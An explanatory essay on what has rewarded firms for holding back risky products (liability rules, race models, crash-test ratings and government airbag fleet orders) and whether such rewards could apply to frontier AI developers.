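# What has rewarded firms for restraint in deploying risky technology, and whether it could work for frontier AI

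## What restraint means and when waiting pays

A company with a new car, drug, aircraft or AI model must decide when to sell it, and to whom. Selling early brings revenue and often a lead over competitors, but it also exposes people to hazards that more testing might have caught. Regulators keep some products off the market until they pass set checks, but firms may lawfully sell many others whose safety they have reason to doubt. A firm that holds such a product back usually loses sales. Rating bodies, large buyers, insurers, courts and the agencies that control access to a market can each, in principle, offset some of that loss.

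Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face this question. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of other American AI firms soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount the episode in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The obstacle they identify is that any firm thinking of easing off may expect its competitors to carry on at full speed.

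### Restraint and care

Restraint means holding back a product because of its risks when the firm could lawfully sell it. The firm might test the product for longer than the law requires, sell it to fewer users, withdraw it from sale, or never release it. A drug company waiting for a regulator's approval is not showing restraint, because it cannot yet lawfully sell the drug. Nor is a carmaker whose factory is behind schedule, because the delay is not a response to risk.

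These choices cost firms different amounts. Longer testing delays all of a product's revenue, while a limited release keeps some of it. A firm that withdraws a product has already spent money launching it. A firm that never releases a product gives up all its sales, though an AI developer can still use an unreleased model for its own work. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares a public release of a new AI model with a pre-release to defenders alone, which leaves attackers one model generation behind. In its calibrated game, the pre-release was the developer's best choice at every cost in the range examined. Selling to fewer users can therefore sometimes benefit a firm without any outside reward.

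Restraint means reducing a firm's activity level, which is how much of a risky activity it does, for example by starting later or selling less widely. Economists who study law distinguish the activity level from care, which is the precaution a firm takes while doing the activity.

| Industry | Care | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Fitting an airbag | Postponing a road-legal model to repeat its crash tests |
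| Drugs | Printing a clearer dosage warning | Selling an approved drug only through specialist clinics |
| Aviation | Installing a back-up sensor | Taking a certified aircraft off sale |

Longer testing straddles the two columns, since the tests are care and the postponed launch is restraint.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that a negligence rule can make people drive carefully and still leave them driving too much. Under that rule, people who cause an accident pay only if they fell short of due care. A careful driver therefore owes nothing to the pedestrians he hits, and he has no reason to count their injuries when he decides whether to make another trip. Under strict liability he pays however careful he was, so he weighs every trip against the harm it may do. The same goes for sellers. Careful taxi drivers under a negligence rule charge fares that leave out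 the pedestrians' losses, so passengers take too many rides.

Negligence law gives a firm whose product may be unsafe a reason to add safeguards, but little reason to delay release once it has added them, unless a court treats waiting as part of due care. Other rewards for care have the same gap. Buyers may pay extra for a car with an airbag, for example, but a firm earns no such premium while it holds a car off the market. Evidence that a scheme made products safer is therefore weak evidence that it would make firms wait.

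### The condition for a delay to pay

A reward is anything of value that a firm gets because it held back: a payment, a discount, a sale, legal protection or access to a market. A loss that careless rivals suffer and the cautious firm avoids also counts, for instance when customers desert the rivals after an accident. If r is the value of these rewards, a delay of t weeks pays when

r + (p0 − p1) × min(L, A) > m × t + s × V

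On the left, p0 is the probability of a serious accident if the firm sells now, and p1 is the probability if it waits. L is what the firm would owe for the harm, A is the assets it can lose, and min(L, A) is the smaller of the two. The right-hand side is the cost of waiting, where m is the weekly profit forgone, s is the chance of losing the lead over rivals, and V is what that lead is worth. The second term already includes the liability the firm avoids by preventing its own accident, so r excludes it.

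Some illustrative numbers, not estimates for a real company, show how the terms compare. Suppose a developer would earn $50 million a week from a new model and considers waiting six weeks, the minimum length of a training delay at Anthropic reported in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Waiting creates a 2% chance of losing a lead worth $20 billion, but it lowers the probability of a disaster by one percentage point. The disaster would do $500 billion of harm, and the developer has $50 billion to lose.

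Waiting then costs the firm $300 million in profit and an expected $400 million from losing its lead, or $700 million in all. It saves the firm 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million. Waiting therefore leaves the firm $200 million worse off, and only a reward above that sum would change its decision.

If the developer could pay for all of the harm, waiting would save it $5 billion, about seven times the cost, and it would wait. It would also wait without a reward if its rivals had to wait too, because s would fall to zero and the cost would drop to $300 million.

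The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. Without any reward, the developer breaks even when the chance of losing the lead is 1% instead of 2%, or when the delay cuts the accident risk by 1.4 percentage points instead of one. Managers who want to release can probably find estimates to support it. The profit term also overstates the cost when customers just buy six weeks later. And p1 is lower than p0 only if the firm uses the time to find and fix faults, because an idle delay only postpones the accident.

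The reward needed also depends on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, a firm that has already taken due care owes nothing after an accident, so the $500 million saving disappears and the reward would have to exceed the full $700 million.

### Harm the firm does not pay for

The min(L, A) term comes from the problem of judgment-proof firms, which cannot pay for all the harm they could cause and so are not fully deterred by liability. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the basic reasoning. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because they can lose only $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose at most $100 million. The developer in the worked example likewise ignores nine-tenths of the possible harm.

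Firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they could cause take too little care and enter dangerous activities too readily. Shavell (2005) returned to both effects in a model of individuals with few assets. A negligence rule reduces the first problem. A firm that takes due care is not liable, so even one with assets somewhat below the possible harm may find due care worthwhile. But the rule does not encourage restraint, because a firm that takes due care can sell as much as it likes without being liable.

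Who suffers the harm matters as much as who could pay for it. In the 1980 paper, Shavell imagined diners who know each restaurant's risk of food poisoning. They avoid the dirty ones, so the market rewards cleanliness without help from the law. Pedestrians can't put the same pressure on taxi firms, because they are not the customers. Economists call their injuries third-party harm, meaning harm to people who neither sell nor buy the product. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) finds that market discipline is weakest for large accidents of this sort and sees the most room for insurers there.

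Compulsory insurance is one remedy for judgment-proof firms. A firm that must insure against the full harm pays for the expected losses through its premiums, so in Shavell's model it enters the activity only when the benefits justify those losses. The drawback is moral hazard, which means that a firm has less reason to take care once an insurer bears its losses. An insurer that can observe how much care firms take will charge careful firms less, which preserves their reason to be careful. If the insurer cannot observe this, a fully covered firm in the model takes no care at all. In Shavell's example, a utility worth $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy might skip inspections it would have paid for if its own $200 million were at stake.

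A firm that uses a delay to fix faults lowers its accident-risk term, because its own product is less likely to cause a disaster, but the delay may do little for the public if someone else soon supplies a substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that defenders put protection in place before attackers find another source. Suppose defenders need a year on average and attackers three months, and the developer holds its model back for twelve months. The formula then gives defenders about a 20% chance of being first, compared with 63% if no substitute ever appears. A government that pays for the delay would therefore get much less safety when a substitute is likely, although the firm's costs are the same.

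### Why competition raises the cost of waiting

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model of a technology race to show where the pressure to cut precautions comes from. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise there is a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

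Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times e. Against that, it adds ε of disaster risk in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. Teams stop trimming when gain and loss balance:

safety level × e / μ = 1 / n

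The safety level is therefore μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1, and the probability of disaster is 1 minus that level. If μ and e both equal 1, disaster has a 50% probability with two teams and 80% with five.

In this score, each unit of precaution takes away one unit of speed, so the model applies to waiting as well as to skimping on safety. Each extra rival makes a team less likely to win, so the team expects less harm from its own carelessness but gains the same advantage from cutting a corner. Smaller stakes instead encourage caution. If e falls to one half, two teams race in complete safety, and the risk with five teams drops to 60%. A smaller e corresponds to a smaller V in the waiting condition.

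Adding rivals makes the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team seldom beats many others. The race is more dangerous if every team knows every other's capability. The 50% and 80% above then rise to 67% and 83%, because a leader with a close second has to cut corners to stay ahead.

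In investment theory, waiting ordinarily becomes more valuable as the harm from an irreversible mistake grows. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of coming second reduces that value. If a rival's failure would ruin everyone, holding back does not protect a firm from it. The argument assumes a strict winner-takes-all race, a strong assumption when several developers sell competing models at once.

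Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing AI labs to estimate how much competition discourages delay. Under a common rule that binds all three, a lab will accept another month of delay if it cuts the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by at least 0.25%. A lab in a race requires a cut of 8.3%, and the contest for the lead accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that. If only one lab slows to the pace the rule would set, the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would bring. The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their sizes, which depend on Gan's assumptions. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research, and the 8.3% falls to 1.7% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

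There is also a little evidence from people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired 338 participants in a game where an unsafe move gained 1.5 steps and a safe one gained one step. Unsafe moves also brought a larger immediate reward, but they added to the player's risk of a setback. Players who had fallen behind, or had just watched an opponent play unsafe, chose unsafe more often. These findings were exploratory. The experiment did not support its preregistered hypotheses, and raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how people played. The game is also very different from how firms make decisions.

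Fudenberg and Koh provide the main theoretical counterexample. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. At low risk, both firms race. At intermediate risk, either racing or slowing down (pacing) can be an equilibrium. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium, so profit-seeking rivals slow down without government intervention. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that speeds up builds a larger lead before its rival can respond.

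Information thus makes racing worse in *Racing to the Precipice* but makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The results differ because the teams in the first model choose only once, while the firms in the second can respond to a rival's sprint by sprinting too, and the prospect of that response deters the rival. AI developers release models repeatedly, which fits the repeated setting better. However, they also keep their strongest models internal for a time, and pacing is hardest to sustain when they do.

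### Five tests for a reward

A reward for restraint has to meet five conditions. Whoever gives the reward must be able to see the restraint and have a reason to reward it. The reward must be large enough, arrive in time, and be hard for either side to game or cancel.

The restaurant example shows why visibility matters. If diners know only the average risk of food poisoning, a restaurant with a cleaner kitchen cannot charge more, and Shavell concludes that kitchens stay dirty. Restraint is harder to see than cleanliness because no product is on sale to inspect, and from outside, a delay for safety looks much like a delay for ordinary bugs. Anyone rewarding restraint needs some record of it, such as a finished product, the test results that worried the firm, or a launch date set before the doubts arose.

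A reward must be large enough to cover what a developer would be short by waiting. In the worked example that shortfall is $200 million, so a $20 million prize would not persuade the developer to wait. Only firms that already meant to wait would collect it.

Who has reason to pay for restraint depends on who would be hurt. Buyers will pay for their own safety, and insurers will pay to avoid claims, but neither has much reason to pay for the safety of third parties unless the law makes them liable. When the harm falls on third parties, the natural payer is therefore usually a government. Even a government should hesitate to pay if a substitute for the withheld product is about to appear.

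Timing matters because a firm bears the costs of waiting immediately, while the rewards may come years later. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $200 million paid five years from now is worth about $124 million today, which is no longer enough to close the gap. Protection from lawsuits has value only if somebody sues, which may happen years after the firm has lost its lead.

A reward that depends on a launch date is easy to game. A firm could announce an early launch it never intended, then collect the reward for delaying it. It could also take the reward and speed up later; in Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to go slow collapses because each lab gains by breaking it. The payer can cheat too, because a buyer or government loses nothing by cancelling the reward after the firm has waited and lost sales it cannot recover. A firm that expects the reward to be cancelled will not wait.

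## Crash-test ratings and car sales

A crash rating is a published score for how well a car protects people in a standard collision. Few buyers can judge a car's structure by looking at it, so the rating helps them in the way a hygiene score would help Shavell's diners. In the United States, the government and an insurer-funded body each publish ratings, and economists have estimated how much a good score adds to sales.

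### How testers rate a car, and who pays them

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has run the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) since the late 1970s. The program now gives cars one to five stars. It is separate from the federal safety standards, so a carmaker may lawfully sell a two-star car. In *Vehicle Safety* (2005), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported that NHTSA crashed cars head-on and from the side and rated their tendency to roll over. NHTSA picked models that it expected to sell well, or that had new structures or better safety equipment. Every new car must carry its stars on a label at the point of sale, according to NHTSA's published ratings data.

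The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a nonprofit that began rating cars in 1995. Three insurance associations founded it in 1959, and together they represented 80% of the American car insurance market (Duong and Scott, 2025, *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race*). IIHS grades a car's performance in each crash test as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Cars with high enough grades across the tests win a Top Safety Pick award, or the more demanding Top Safety Pick+.

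Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020) explain in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine* how IIHS grades side-impact tests. A 1,500 kg barrier hits the stationary car at 50 km/h. Engineers measure how far the pillar beside the driver has moved inward, and sensors in the dummies record the forces on the head, neck, torso and pelvis. Each reading falls into one of four bands, and each part of the body takes the grade of its worst reading. A demerit system then combines these grades into one for the whole test. Two cars that are almost equally safe can fall into different bands. In one of the paper's illustrations, 12.4 cm of intrusion earns the top grade and 12.5 cm does not.

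No single driver would pay for a crash test, which wrecks a new car and produces a result that every other buyer can read for free. A carmaker could afford the test but would be tempted to publish only its good results, so buyers would discount them. Insurers pay claims when their customers get hurt, so they gain from safer cars whoever makes them. Pruitt and Hoffer (2004), in *Crash Test Dummies*, found that injury claims within a class of car correlate strongly with crash-test ratings.

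An insurer acting alone would still get only its own share of the savings. Suppose a testing programme costs $10 million a year and cuts claims across the industry by $50 million. An insurer with a tenth of the market would save $5 million, too little to justify funding the programme alone, but a group with 80% of the market would save $40 million. Actual contributions to IIHS and its data affiliate total $600 million over the years, according to *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026).

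### What dealers reported

IIHS surveyed dealers by telephone to find out whether good ratings increased sales. Its first two surveys each followed results from the small overlap test, which it introduced in 2012. In this test, the driver's-side quarter of the car's front end hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph, much as when a car clips a tree.

The Volvo S60 was a top performer in the first results, released in August 2012. Two to three weeks later, Cicchino (2012) interviewed managers at 206 of the 314 American Volvo dealerships for *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test*. Those who gave sales figures reported that S60 sales rose 41%, and sales of all Volvos 18%, from the week before the announcement to the week after. About half the dealers said more customers were calling or visiting about the S60.

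The second survey added a poorly rated car. In May 2013 the Subaru Forester did well in the test and the Jeep Patriot got the lowest grade. Television stations broadcast the results 790 times. *Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test Results on Vehicle Sales* (Cicchino, 2013) reports interviews with 275 dealers for each brand, nearly all of whom supplied sales figures. The table separates the two tested models from the rest of each brand.

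| Model | Week before | Week of results | Week after | Change, before to after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subaru Forester | 1,243 | 1,203 | 1,422 | +14% |
| Other Subarus | 2,727 | 2,592 | 2,975 | +9% |
| Jeep Patriot | 426 | 398 | 419 | −2% |
| Other Jeeps | 1,888 | 1,808 | 1,906 | +1% |

Most of the Forester's gain matched a rise across the whole brand. If its sales had grown only as fast as those of other Subarus, the 261 dealers would have sold about 1,356 Foresters in the final week. They sold 66 more, or roughly one extra car for every four dealerships.

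The rise in the other models has at least two possible explanations. In *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013), IIHS suggested that one good result improves the entire brand's image. Holiday promotions could also explain the rise, since the final week included the Saturday of Memorial Day weekend, when many dealers hold sales. Jeep's flat figures are evidence against a general holiday effect, but they cannot rule out a promotion by Subaru alone.

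The surveys have other weaknesses. Dealers supplied their own numbers, and the Subaru and Jeep dealers did so at least three weeks after the period covered. Of the dealers reached, 77% at Subaru completed the interview but only 51% at Jeep. The Volvo survey had no comparison group. Neither survey adjusted for the age of a model's design, although Liu and colleagues found that newly redesigned cars tend both to sell better and to win awards. IIHS also has an interest in the answer, because its ratings can influence carmakers only if carmakers believe that buyers respond. Its president, Adrian Lund, said "Safety sells" when IIHS publicised the results.

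A two-week comparison may also capture a brief peak in attention. In *Web Traffic on IIHS.org Vehicle Rating Pages*, Brumbelow tracked visits to the institute's website after three announcements in 2015 and 2016. Five weeks after two of the announcements, visits to the affected cars' pages were still 28% to 29% above their earlier level. Five weeks after the third, which covered headlights, visits had fallen back to slightly below their earlier level. Good and poor grades in individual tests drew similar interest.

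The Jeep Patriot, which was rated poorly, is the most telling case for whether poor ratings reduce sales of unsafe cars. Dealers sold seven fewer Patriots, and only 5% of Jeep dealers had heard a customer express second thoughts because of the crash tests. Only 38% of the dealers knew of the poor rating before the interview.

### What sales records and share prices show

Pruitt and Hoffer studied an earlier form of publicity, the IIHS crash tests that NBC showed on *Dateline*. They found no effect on market shares or share prices, and suggested that this was partly because of how the broadcasts presented the tests.

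The share-price result is weak evidence that ratings don't matter. A large carmaker sells dozens of models, so even a substantial rise in one model's sales may be undetectable among the ordinary movements of the company's share price. The lack of any change in market shares is stronger evidence, and it contradicts the idea that every well-publicised test changes what people buy.

Later work finds that car sales respond clearly to the Top Safety Pick award. Duong and Scott, who presented their paper at the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting, used year-to-year changes in IIHS's criteria. In 2017, for instance, a car could win the award regardless of its grade in one of the eight tests, but in 2018 it needed at least an acceptable grade in that test. A model could therefore lose the award without becoming less safe. By comparing models with the same test grades, they could separate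 the effect of the award from that of the car's quality.

They applied this method to new-car registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019 and found that an award raised demand for a model by about 11%, enough to lift a typical model's market share from 0.60% to 0.66%. As a check, they scored the cars against the criteria of earlier years. These hypothetical awards had no significant effect on sales, as one would expect if buyers were responding to the real ones, but the estimates were imprecise.

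The 11% includes the effect of any extra advertising by carmakers and dealers who had an award to promote, so the profit is smaller than the sales figure implies. It is still much better evidence than the dealer surveys because it covers several years, uses official registrations, and deals directly with the problem that safer cars may sell well for other reasons.

Liu and colleagues analysed monthly national sales in America from 2013 to 2017 and also found that the award raised demand, a result significant at the 1% level. Buyers appeared to respond to the award but ignore the detailed grades behind it. This may help explain why the result differs from that of the *Dateline* study, because an award sums up many tests in a badge that a carmaker can advertise all year.

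An 11% gain over a year equals nearly six weeks of ordinary sales, a substantial reward for changing a seat belt or strengthening a door pillar. But much of the gain must be sales taken from rival models, so it shrinks as more rivals win the same award.

### How carmakers responded

Carmakers' response is clearest after the introduction of the small overlap test. The average car scored about "marginal" on the test in 2012. Carmakers then redesigned the structure of 97 models, and by 2016 three-quarters of them had earned the top grade, according to Liu and colleagues.

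IIHS suspected that some manufacturers had strengthened only the driver's side, which was the side it tested. It confirmed this in a small sample and added a passenger-side test in 2017. Cars that took the new test averaged 2.3 on the passenger's side and 3.4 on the driver's, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (good). Liu and colleagues also found that results for some side-impact measurements clustered just inside the limit for a better grade. Carmakers were clearly designing for the test, although a stronger driver's side does make drivers safer.

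A pass mark also hides differences between cars on the same side of it. Liu and colleagues estimated the death rate due to each car's design, excluding the effect of who drives it. The middle half of award-winning cars ranged from 6.8 to 8.5 driver deaths per million vehicles per quarter, and the safest had 5.5. In a simulation that kept designs unchanged, replacing the award with a precise score cut deaths by 7.4%, or by 5.2% once carmakers adjusted their prices. Some award winners lost as much as half their sales in the simulation. Under the current award, a carmaker whose car already qualifies therefore gains little from making it safer.

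Estimates of the lives saved are large but uncertain. Schumacher and colleagues, writing for IIHS, put the total at 48,352 from 1999 to 2024. They compared actual deaths with the number expected if the share of cars with good grades had stayed at its starting level. Their estimate therefore includes lives saved by improvements that carmakers might have made without the tests. They calculated belted and unbelted deaths separately but did not adjust for the driver's age or sex.

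Careful drivers may also choose cars with good ratings. Liu and colleagues estimate that driving habits alone make people in award-winning cars about 22% less likely to die. That difference could explain the 20% benefit for belted occupants that Schumacher and colleagues attribute to a good small-overlap grade, but it is too small to explain their 47% figure for the side test.

Sheehan-Connor (2022), in *Reducing informational asymmetry impacts choices and improves safety*, used a different method, based on the years in which carmakers redesigned their models. It estimated that the IIHS tests prevent 1,650 deaths a year, close to the IIHS figure, which works out at about 1,860. An earlier conference paper, *Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives* (2014), shows why redesign years are informative. Driver death rates in head-on collisions showed no trend among cars redesigned before the tests began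 in 1995, but fell among those redesigned afterwards.

### When nearly every car scores well

Crash-test ratings become less useful as they succeed, because more cars earn high scores. Most cars now get four or five stars from NCAP, and scores below three are rare. Daniel Greene of the National Consumers League, a consumer group, called the five-star rating "a mere participation trophy" in *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program*. It can't help a buyer choose between two five-star cars, and a carmaker gains no advantage from a score its competitors share.

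IIHS drops tests that have become easy and adds harder ones. It ended its roof-strength test in 2022 because virtually every car was earning a good grade. That year it also changed one of its frontal tests to put more weight on protecting people in the back seat. For its 2026 awards, IIHS (2026) required a good grade in that test. Top Safety Pick+ also required better automatic braking, which IIHS tested at up to 43 mph. Carmakers adapted quickly, and 63 models had qualified by March 2026, up from 48 at the same point a year earlier. IIHS counted 84 winners by the end of the 2025 season.

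The government moved more slowly. In late 2024 NHTSA announced that it would add pedestrian protection and more driver-assistance technologies to NCAP from the 2026 model year. An association of nearly all the major carmakers complained that the agency had not published its pedestrian test procedures, and NHTSA postponed the changes by a year (Claims Journal, 2025). The complaint may have been fair, since carmakers can't prepare for a test without knowing the procedure, but the delay also gave them another year of holding their existing stars without a harder test. NHTSA released the first pedestrian results in September 2026, and 102 models from ten carmakers met the criteria.

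### Why the mechanism suits cars

A car buyer expects to ride in the car, often with family, so the person who pays for better crash protection also benefits from it. The tests are also repeatable. IIHS can crash two models into the same barrier at the same speed and compare the damage, and a car's structure varies little between units of the same model. Buyers can see the results before they choose, on a window label or in an advertisement.

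The same features limit what ratings can do for people outside the car. Extra weight protects a car's own occupants but endangers people in any vehicle it hits. Duong and Scott estimate that an additional 1,000 pounds in the opposing vehicle raises the chance of a death by about 31%. Frontal ratings leave weight out because the test uses a fixed barrier, which simulates a crash between two equally heavy cars. Including weight would give buyers more accurate information but could make the roads more dangerous for everyone else, because buyers would respond to a fleet that was 100 pounds heavier by choosing cars about seven pounds heavier themselves.

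A tester can partly solve this problem by requiring cars to protect third parties to earn the same award. IIHS now requires a car to brake well for pedestrians to be a Top Safety Pick. If buyers look only at the badge, as Liu and colleagues found, a carmaker earns the same sales gain for protecting pedestrians as for protecting passengers. This works only if the tester is willing to consider the safety of people who are not customers.

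### Care earned the reward

Crash ratings have mainly rewarded care, and the Nissan Kicks shows why they seldom reward restraint. The version redesigned for the 2025 model year got a poor grade in the test that emphasises back-seat protection. Nissan kept selling it and later changed the rear seat belts. In October, IIHS (2026) gave the Kicks a Top Safety Pick award, but only for cars built after June 2026. IIHS reported that Hyundai's Palisade likewise qualified for the higher award only after Hyundai changed its rear seat-belt buckles.

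Suppose a carmaker can sell 1,000 cars a week, needs ten weeks to fix a fault, and would sell 1,110 a week with an award. If it launches immediately and fixes the fault during production, it sells 10,000 cars before the award arrives. If it waits, it sells none in those ten weeks and then gets the same award. Waiting would be more profitable only if the early poor grade kept hurting sales after the fix, and there is little sign of that in the Patriot's figures. The rating depends on the state of the car, so the firm gets nothing extra for having kept a worse version off the road.

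A carmaker has more reason to delay a launch when it can't fix a fault once production has started. Liu and colleagues found that about 14% of newly redesigned models gained an award they had not held the year before, compared with 3% of other models. Major redesigns come only about every five years, so a firm that launches a model with a weak structure may miss several years of awards. In the example, a ten-week delay that secured an award for two years would gain more sales than it lost, because the award would add more than eleven weeks' worth of ordinary sales. The dealer surveys and demand studies didn't examine launch dates, so they don't show how often carmakers have delayed launches for this reason.

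## Safety conditions set by large buyers

An organisation that buys thousands of cars can make a safety feature a condition of the order, whereas a crash rating rewards a carmaker only if thousands of separate buyers notice it.

Such an order guarantees sales that cover part of the cost of design, tooling and testing, which is much the same for 5,000 cars as for 500,000. It also shows that at least one buyer wants the feature. Because the order excludes rivals that can't meet the condition, the winner gains the sale of the whole car and not just a premium for one part.

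Suppose an airbag costs $10 million to develop and $200 to make. The firm expects 50,000 private buyers to pay $300 each, which would recover $5 million of the development cost. If a government orders another 5,000 at $1,200 each, that covers the other $5 million and the project breaks even.

### General Motors tries first

General Motors (GM) offered airbags without any such order, as an option on large Buicks, Cadillacs and Oldsmobiles in the 1974 to 1976 model years. GM tooled up to make more than 100,000 cars with airbags but sold little more than 10,000, according to *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*, a University of California history by Abeles, Burke and colleagues (2004). Stars and Stripes (1990) reported that fewer than 1% of buyers chose the option.

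Dealers blamed the low sales of airbags on their price, which ran from $225 to $315. But a newspaper survey in 1976 found that dealers rarely mentioned airbags and often talked customers out of them. GM replied that it had supplied a ten-minute film and bought full-page advertisements. Abeles and colleagues also blame the government for not introducing an expected rule that would have made GM's rivals fit airbags too. GM lost money on every airbag at such low volumes.

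A fleet order gets round the dealers, since a buyer who has already specified an airbag doesn't need a salesman to recommend it.

### The federal order

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys cars and other supplies for federal agencies. Gerald Carmen, who ran it in the early 1980s, wanted to use its orders to improve products for everyone. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, in *Government Could Become Nation's Shrewdest Consumer*, praised Carmen for pressing carmakers to put better windscreens, brake lights and airbags in the agency's 84,000-vehicle fleet. GM opposed the airbag specification, and only Ford bid.

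NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, paid for the airbags in the fleet of 5,000 cars, at an estimated $1,050 a car, or about $5.25 million in total. GAO reported these terms at Congress's request in *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984). It found no undue competitive advantage for the supplier, but warned that the fleet was too small to show statistically whether airbags saved lives. The fleet could still test whether carmakers could produce airbags, whether they were reliable and whether drivers would accept them.

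Ford was due to start deliveries in October 1984. Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, marked the handover of the Tempo saloons in February 1985 (Dole 1985, *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*). She hoped the purchase would lead carmakers to offer airbags to the public, and lead private companies to order them for their own fleets.

The order probably covered only part of Ford's costs. A later study for NHTSA estimated that a Tempo airbag, with normal mark-ups, would have to sell for $815 if Ford made 25,000 and $258 if it made 350,000. If the cost is a fixed sum plus a constant amount per car, these prices imply about $15 million in fixed costs and $215 for each airbag. The government's $1,050 a car would then have covered about $4.2 million of the fixed costs, a little over a quarter. This rough calculation rests on two estimates, but it suggests that Ford needed many more customers.

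### Insurers buy, and Ford offers airbags to the public

Some of those customers were insurers. Travelers ordered 600 Tempos for its staff around the time of the federal handover, and USAA, State Farm and Allstate also bought some, according to Nader in *GM Seat Belt Drive Merely a Smoke Screen to Kill Air Bags*. A Travelers executive said the firm wanted to protect its employees and set an example. Insurers also stood to save on claims, as with crash tests. By 1986 Travelers had nearly 2,000 of the cars and the others had a few hundred each.

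By the spring of 1986, Ford was offering the driver's airbag to the public as an option on the Tempo and its sister model, the Mercury Topaz (Driver, *Saving Face*, 1986). The option cost as much as $815, and Ford reportedly lost money even at that price. Ford sold between 10,000 and 12,000 in the first year with no advertising. Would-be buyers complained of resistance from dealers, as GM's customers had a decade earlier.

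In April 1987 GSA announced a $12 million contract for another 1,500 cars with airbags, or $8,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* (1987). That summer a Ford vice-president reviewed the record of 18,000 airbag-equipped Fords, according to Nader's *Ford Forging Ahead*. Federal agencies, including the Defense Department, had by then ordered 6,800, more than a third as many.

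The fleet also produced a safety record. Roberts (1989) estimated in *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989* that the federal Tempos had covered 250 million miles. Their airbags had inflated in 126 crashes, with no severe or critical injuries reported. One airbag inflated by mistake, in an empty parked car. One driver died when a Tempo hit a heavy truck at a closing speed of about 95 mph and the impact destroyed the electrical system before the airbag could inflate.

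Without a comparison group, these figures can't show how many injuries the airbags prevented. Carmakers had held back partly because they feared lawsuits over airbags that failed to inflate or inflated for no reason, and the figures did address that fear.

### How much the order changed

American carmakers sold few cars with airbags until several years after the federal order. The table shows how many cars with a driver's airbag each of the three big Detroit companies sold in the United States, based on figures from Abeles and colleagues.

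| Model year | Chrysler | Ford | GM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 58,730 | 13,471 | 2,896 |
| 1989 | 144,912 | 223,455 | 276,190 |
| 1990 | 653,536 | 770,305 | 416,648 |

Ford's head start gave it little lasting advantage. Chrysler entered the market late in the 1988 model year and outsold Ford four to one that year. Mercedes-Benz had announced an optional airbag in January 1983, before the federal order, and by the 1988 model year it was selling more airbag-equipped cars in America than the three Detroit companies combined.

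Carmakers also faced growing legal pressure before Ford delivered any Tempos. In 1981 the Reagan administration scrapped a rule requiring automatic crash protection. An appeals court ordered the government to restore it in August 1982, as reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *It's seat belts or air bags, court tells US carmakers* (1982). While the case was waiting to go before the Supreme Court, the trade magazine Automotive Fleet mentioned GSA's plan to buy up to 5,000 airbag cars. The plan came before the Court ruled in 1983 that the repeal was unlawful, but Ford already had reason to expect some kind of rule.

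In July 1984, Dole issued a new rule requiring automatic protection in 10% of each company's cars from September 1986, rising to 100% for the 1990 model year. During the phase-in, each car with an airbag counted as one and a half cars, so a company could meet a quota of 150,000 by putting airbags in 100,000 cars.

The rule explains the timing better than it explains the choice of airbags. Carmakers could comply more cheaply with automatic seat belts, which wrap around the occupant without being fastened by hand. In the 1990 model year they sold about six million cars with automatic belts and only 2.3 million with driver's airbags. Japanese companies fitted airbags to 6% of the cars they sold in America that year and domestic companies to a third, though both faced the same rule.

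Chrysler's decision helps explain that difference. Stars and Stripes reported that its chairman, Lee Iacocca, had opposed airbags as president of Ford but changed his mind because demand was growing and designs had become cheaper and more reliable. Chrysler made driver's airbags standard on six car lines in 1988 and on all its American-built cars for 1990. Its television advertisements featured drivers who had survived crashes. GM later brought its own plans forward by a year, citing customer demand and Chrysler's success, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1991).

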